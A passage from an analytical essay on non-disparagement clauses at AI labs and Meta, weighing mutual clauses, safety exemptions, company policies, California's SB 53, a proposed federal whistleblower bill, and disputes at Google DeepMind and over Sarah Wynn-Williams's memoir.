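The exemption leaves room for dispute over what counts as safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, wrote in *AI #72* that it was reasonably normal for a business to ask people it had fired to sign such a clause in return for severance, provided that they could disclose it and that safety was an exception. But he worried that Anthropic would say "no that wasn't safety" when a criticism made it angry. Nanda said he had been somewhat sad about public comments by Clark and Dario Amodei that, if he had understood them correctly, it was too early to regulate AI. A critic of the company would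 call that a safety concern, but the company could call it politics and argue that the exemption didn't apply.

The lab might also use the exemption. It could tell the reporter that it had dismissed the researcher for being careless with secrets, and call that a safety matter. To prevent this, the contract would have to give the exemption only to the employee, and the clause would then no longer be fully mutual.

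### The case for mutual clauses

A mutual clause gives a researcher a contract claim if a former manager disparages them, even where defamation law would not help. It also gives the company a reason to tell its managers to be careful. Shen objects that employees rarely learn of a breach and can hardly prove one. That weakens the protection, but most people would still rather have a promise that is hard to enforce than none.

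Defenders also pointed out that severance is money employees have not already earned. The commenter who posted the law firm's template, which they had obtained for a startup, argued that anyone who wants to criticize the company can decline to sign and lose only a few weeks' or months' pay. This distinguishes Anthropic's severance from OpenAI's threat to employees' equity. The argument applies less well to the employment contracts outside the United States that McCandlish mentioned, because refusing a term may mean refusing the job. Even Nanda, who had a lawyer and no equity at stake, barely considered turning the money down.

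A company might argue that it would pay less severance if it could not require silence in return. The nearest evidence, from settlements over sexual harassment and assault, suggests otherwise. A policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) includes accounts that settlement amounts did not drop after California's STAND Act limited secrecy in these cases. It also describes how enforced silence had isolated survivors and made it harder for them to find work. But people who settle a harassment case are giving up a legal claim in return for the money. Most dismissed researchers have no such claim, so a company could cut their severance more easily.

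How harshly people judged Anthropic also depended on how common the clauses are. The same commenter had received two severance templates, one from an investor and one from a law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. The commenter also quoted an estimate that 70–80% of startups have a similar non-disparagement clause, but the estimate came from Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, and was not based on a survey. The personnel executive whom Leonhardt interviewed is a better source. She had never seen such an agreement without the clause, though she too was speaking from her own experience. The law firm's template bound only the employee, so it shows that one-way clauses are common but doesn't support the use of mutual ones.

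kave, another participant, thought Anthropic's conduct somewhat less bad if a lawyer had put standard clauses into a first draft and no employee had ever objected. It would be quite bad if Anthropic's leaders had chosen the clause, or had kept it when someone asked to remove it. A later critic of the company reported that Anthropic had rejected at least one such request, without identifying the employee. If that is right, the clause was no longer just a leftover from a template.

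The most persuasive defence concerns dismissals. According to the commenter with the templates, people often leave with an incomplete picture of why they lost their jobs. The company may be unable to correct it in public, because the full story includes confidential facts about other employees and telling it risks a lawsuit. If the former employee goes to the press, readers get an account that the company cannot easily answer. A mutual promise of silence spares both sides this public dispute, and both may well want it when they sign.

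### The case against

The researcher gives up much more than the company under a mutual clause. A company seldom needs to criticize a former researcher, but the researcher gives up the right to criticize an organisation that may become far more important after the clause is signed. When Nanda left in mid-2022, Anthropic had not yet released a product. Two years later it was one of the leading AI developers, and he was still bound by terms agreed when hardly anyone outside the field had heard of the company.

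The people who lose most from these agreements are not parties to them. Sockin and colleagues describe the harm to job seekers and better employers as an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the deal. An applicant who would gladly pay to learn what a former employee thinks cannot make an offer, because the applicant doesn't know that there is anything to learn. The company's promise compensates the employee, who has already been paid, but does not reduce the harm to the applicant or other outsiders.

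Outsiders also get less reliable information. The Upjohn Institute notes that job seekers find reviews more credible when the reviewer is less anonymous, and a clause that makes it risky for critics to use their own names pushes them towards anonymity. For example, the public learned about Anthropic's practice from Habryka's first comment, which relied on a source they could not identify and evidence he could not show. Until Nanda spoke, people had to decide how far to trust Habryka.

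Dismissals are a harder case. A one-way clause lets the company give its version while the employee can't answer, which is unfair to the employee and may mislead everyone else. A mutual clause silences both, which is fairer to the employee, but a reporter trying to find out whether a lab fired someone for raising concerns then has neither account. Even a self-serving explanation from the company would have given the reporter something to check.

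McCandlish also mentioned an anonymous line through which staff could report breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety commitments. An employee explained that it ran on an outside company's platform and that people could still use it after leaving. Reports went to McCandlish by default, but anyone who didn't trust him could go to the board, where the person responsible was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. Commenters doubted that a complaint about either sibling would get a fair hearing, and the employee said he would suggest adding another board member as an option. The line may well help Anthropic correct its own mistakes, but it doesn't inform the public.

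### A narrower promise

One commenter proposed a compromise for cases where a company fires someone for what it believes are good reasons and expects that person to complain loudly and unfairly. The company could pay for a promise that covered only complaints about the firing. The former employee could still say that they had taken money to keep quiet about it. They could also publish an opinion, formed years later from public information, that the company was doing the wrong thing.

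A narrower clause, barring only complaints about the dismissal, would have met most of the objections to Nanda's clause. It covers awkward dismissals, which are the best reason for having a clause, and it permits the essay in the table. It could be mutual without much harm, since the company would be silent only on the same narrow subject as the employee. The proposal fails when the dismissal is the safety issue. The researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 called the company's reasons pretexts, and a promise not to complain about being fired would have stopped them from saying so. A lab using the narrower clause would have to exempt such disputes, even though they involve the dismissals it would most want to keep quiet.

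## Company rules, new laws and contract disputes in 2025 and 2026

For three months, former Anthropic employees had little to rely on except McCandlish's comments on LessWrong. In October 2024 the company added a commitment to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could impede or discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. If it offered an agreement containing a non-disparagement clause, the signer would remain free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed.

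This commitment still allows a mutual clause. Anthropic could pay a dismissed researcher never to call its managers incompetent, and promise not to disparage the researcher in return, as long as the researcher could disclose the clause and speak about safety. Zvi's worry about who decides what counts as safety therefore remains. But the commitment goes a little further than exempting speech about safety, because it also rules out clauses that discourage such speech. A clause vague enough to keep a cautious researcher quiet would break it, even if a court would eventually have sided with the researcher.

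Anthropic's commitment on non-disparagement lasts only as long as the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contains it, and the company can change that policy. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3.0, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite. In the introduction, Anthropic calls its governance commitments "similar to those in our previous RSP". The non-disparagement rule has therefore probably survived, but "similar" does not guarantee it, and a departing employee would be safer with the exemption written into their contract.

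Anthropic also has a policy on reporting breaches of its safety commitments and protecting those who report them. An update posted in March 2026 added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. When the policy first appeared, AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, noted that it was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because policies that were not yet public covered other misconduct and violations of law. Like the anonymous line that McCandlish mentioned, Anthropic's policy on safety breaches doesn't cover public criticism.

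OpenAI published its own Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The policy covers how staff can report suspected wrongdoing and protects them from retaliation. For future departures, the company's May 2024 promise covered only the standard exit paperwork, not terms that a senior employee negotiates individually. OpenAI could therefore still agree to a mutual clause too, and the promise did not require such a clause to exempt statements about safety. When Altman wrote in August 2024 that the company had "voided non-disparagement terms for current and former employees", he left out the exception for mutual agreements.

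### California's SB 53 and the federal bill

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a "covered employee" from telling certain people about certain dangers. A non-disparagement clause, whether mutual or one-way, cannot block such a report.

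The protection is narrow, however. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who makes models faster probably doesn't qualify. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

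The Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so a covered employee can report a breach of the framework as a violation in itself. Before 2026, a lab that abandoned a published safety promise might have broken no law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their officers and directors on the reports every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. This partly addresses the concern of commenters who doubted that one Amodei sibling would give a fair hearing to a complaint about the other.

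Former employees are in a weaker position because the Act does not expressly cover them. Someone who signs a severance agreement on their last day could argue that they were still an employee when the company made the contract. Someone who spots a danger in the company's published reports a year after leaving would have more trouble claiming protection. California's general whistleblower law covers a wider range of staff but, as Bullock pointed out, does not protect what they tell the press.

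The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and a companion bill was introduced in the House. It would cover current and former employees and contractors. They could tell regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own superiors about violations of federal law involving AI, or about a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. No employment contract could waive these rights. The bill went to committee in both chambers and will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

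Even if the bill passed, the researcher in the previous section's example could take the essay's argument to a senator but would still need the company's permission, or an exception in the contract, to publish that argument. Lawmakers have a reason to treat reports to government differently from publication, because a regulator can check a confidential report without spreading trade secrets or ruining a company over a mistake. But the researcher's essay contains no secrets, so that reason doesn't apply to it.

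### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The dispute at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, concerned ordinary employment contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned on 20 October 2026 over what Google was already doing for the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn on humanity.

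Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life. In the BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), she said she was speaking anyway because the public ought to know and because "talking about facts is not criticizing". Other employees told the BBC that their contracts made them afraid to discuss AI safety or the use of AI in war.

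Her colleagues then read their own contracts and found similar terms. The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts, interviewed two current employees and broke the story on 3 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many had signed the clause as a condition of employment, and that dozens joined an internal discussion about it, some invoking Orwell's *1984*. If they had to look the clause up, it can't have kept them quiet before. Hilton had suggested the same about some of OpenAI's former staff. Once the story broke, though, staff at the lab knew about the clause and had reason to fear it.

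The clause was apparently one-way, since press accounts describe what staff may not say about Google but mention no promise by Google in return. Recruits sign it when they join DeepMind, whereas the agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic were signed by people who were leaving. Nanda knew what he had seen at Anthropic when he took the money, and he had a lawyer. A new recruit at DeepMind gives up the right to criticize the company before knowing whether there is anything to criticize, and receives no separate payment for it. British law requires independent advice on settlement agreements, but not when someone accepts a job.

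Liguori's distinction between facts and criticism is less clear than she suggested. She told Ette Media in *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) that Google's own people and an outside consultancy had warned the company that its cloud contract with Israel could facilitate human rights violations. That is a factual claim, but it is also about as damaging as anything a former employee could say. A clause forbidding criticism would be nearly useless to Google if it allowed any criticism that consisted of facts.

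British whistleblowing law might protect part of what she said. It protects people after they leave a job and covers disclosures of information, so it is more likely to protect her account of the warnings than her remark to the BBC that Google's military work made her ashamed to work there. To be protected when speaking to the press, she would also have to show, among other things, that she reasonably believed the information was substantially true, that she wasn't acting for personal gain, and that going to the press was reasonable in the circumstances. She wouldn't know whether she had met these conditions until a tribunal ruled.

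An exemption like Anthropic's for safety concerns might not have covered her either, because Google could argue that selling AI to an army is a question of ethics or foreign policy rather than safety.

### Does a promise not to enforce restore speech?

Google made two concessions. An executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and a spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes the change as deleting the part that extended the ban past employment. On that account, new staff still cannot publicly criticize Google while they work there. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns, and the spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" (The A.V. Club, *NDA-bound Google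 researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*).

Staff wanted the clause removed from existing contracts too. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), they argued that an executive's assurance left them uncertain whether they could speak publicly. One of them told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its only purpose was to intimidate people.

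The assurance offers some protection, because Google would look very bad if it sued a former researcher after telling its staff, and in effect the press, that it wouldn't. Under English law, a court can also stop a company from going back on a clear promise not to rely on a contract term if someone has acted on that promise and breaking it would be unfair. Liguori welcomed the news. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but that being sued by Google was a far more serious risk.

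An executive's promise not to enforce the clause is weaker than an amended contract. The company may be able to withdraw the promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, and a former employee who wants to rely on it has to prove what the executive said and whom it covered. A researcher deciding whether to publish a critical book in 2030 would have to trust managers who may not have joined Google yet. Google could remove the doubt by signing one short deed that releases everyone, because English law lets a company give up a contractual right by deed even if it receives nothing in return. By keeping the clause while disclaiming any intention to use it, Google gave staff a reason to suspect that it wanted the option of enforcing it.

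Some of OpenAI's former staff received a similar assurance in 2024, while others obtained a release. It is too early to tell whether Google's assurance has worked. The two employees who spoke to the Post stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, but they still worked there, and the assurance covered only people who had left. A better test would be whether former staff who kept quiet before November begin to speak under their own names.

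Current staff may be deterred less by the contract than by the risk to their jobs. An employer can discipline someone for attacking it in public even without a non-disparagement clause, and Liguori described colleagues who feared for their careers. The concession therefore most helps people who are about to leave. It also gives employees who want to speak out a reason to resign first, after which they no longer see what the lab is doing.

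### What the outspoken resignations show

Several people spoke out in the autumn of 2026 without waiting for permission. Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google's oversight was insufficient to deploy AI safely in classified military settings. Kanchwala reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that two DeepMind safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, had resigned in September with warnings about AI. Kirsch's statement would plainly disparage Google under a broad clause, but Chughtai's warning that AI progress may be outpacing research on controlling it might not, because it concerned the whole field.

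Jacob Coxon went further when he resigned from Anthropic that same month. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Anthropic promises in its policy not to restrict this kind of criticism, and his case is consistent with the company keeping that promise.

Coxon's case is weak evidence about everyone else, because someone who resigns, as Coxon did, usually has no severance agreement to sign. People who resign in protest are also unusually willing to take risks. If ten dismissed researchers accepted money and said nothing, the public would hear about Coxon but not about them. Only the companies can count the severance agreements to find out how common that is.

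### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Hilton had thought that OpenAI would never sue a former employee because it would look terrible. Meta, the owner of Facebook, took legal action against one despite that risk. Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until it dismissed her in 2017. She signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left and reportedly received about $780,000. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir about Facebook's leaders, its dealings with China and the sexual harassment she said she had experienced there. Her contract was of the same general kind as those the AI labs used, though the book is not about AI safety.

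Meta went to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and won an emergency order within days of the book's publication. The arbitrator found that Meta was likely to succeed on its claim under the non-disparagement clause, and ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and making further disparaging statements. Her publisher replied that the order did not address the claims in the book, and kept selling it because the publisher had not signed an agreement with Meta. Meta called the book false, but did not have to prove that to enforce the clause.

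The sums involved explain why such an order can silence someone when a contract did not. Louise Haigh, a former cabinet minister, told the British parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's UK Arbitration 'Threatens to Bankrupt' Facebook Whistleblower, Says Her Lawyer*. At that rate, sixteen remarks would cost more than the whole payout. Meta answered that she had entered the agreement voluntarily and had not so far had to pay anything. The penalty can still deter her from speaking even if she never pays it. Wynn-Williams has described censoring herself, and in 2026 she filed her own lawsuit over the dispute.

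In April 2025, a month after the order, she was able to testify to a Senate subcommittee about Facebook's conduct in China. SB 53 and the federal bill would draw roughly the same line for AI workers, who could tell lawmakers or officials things they might not be allowed to publish. Readers still learned most of what she had to say, because the book was already printed and the dispute helped make it a bestseller. A researcher who first discussed a draft with the company's lawyers might never have got it into print.

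Meta's behaviour is the best public clue to whether the clause was mutual. When the book came out, the company told reporters that it had fired Wynn-Williams for "poor performance and toxic behavior". A promise not to disparage her would ordinarily forbid that statement. Either Meta had made no such promise, or it believed that her book had released it from one, since a serious breach by one side can free the other. In the second case, a mutual clause would stop protecting employees once they spoke out, which is when a company has most reason to attack their reputation.
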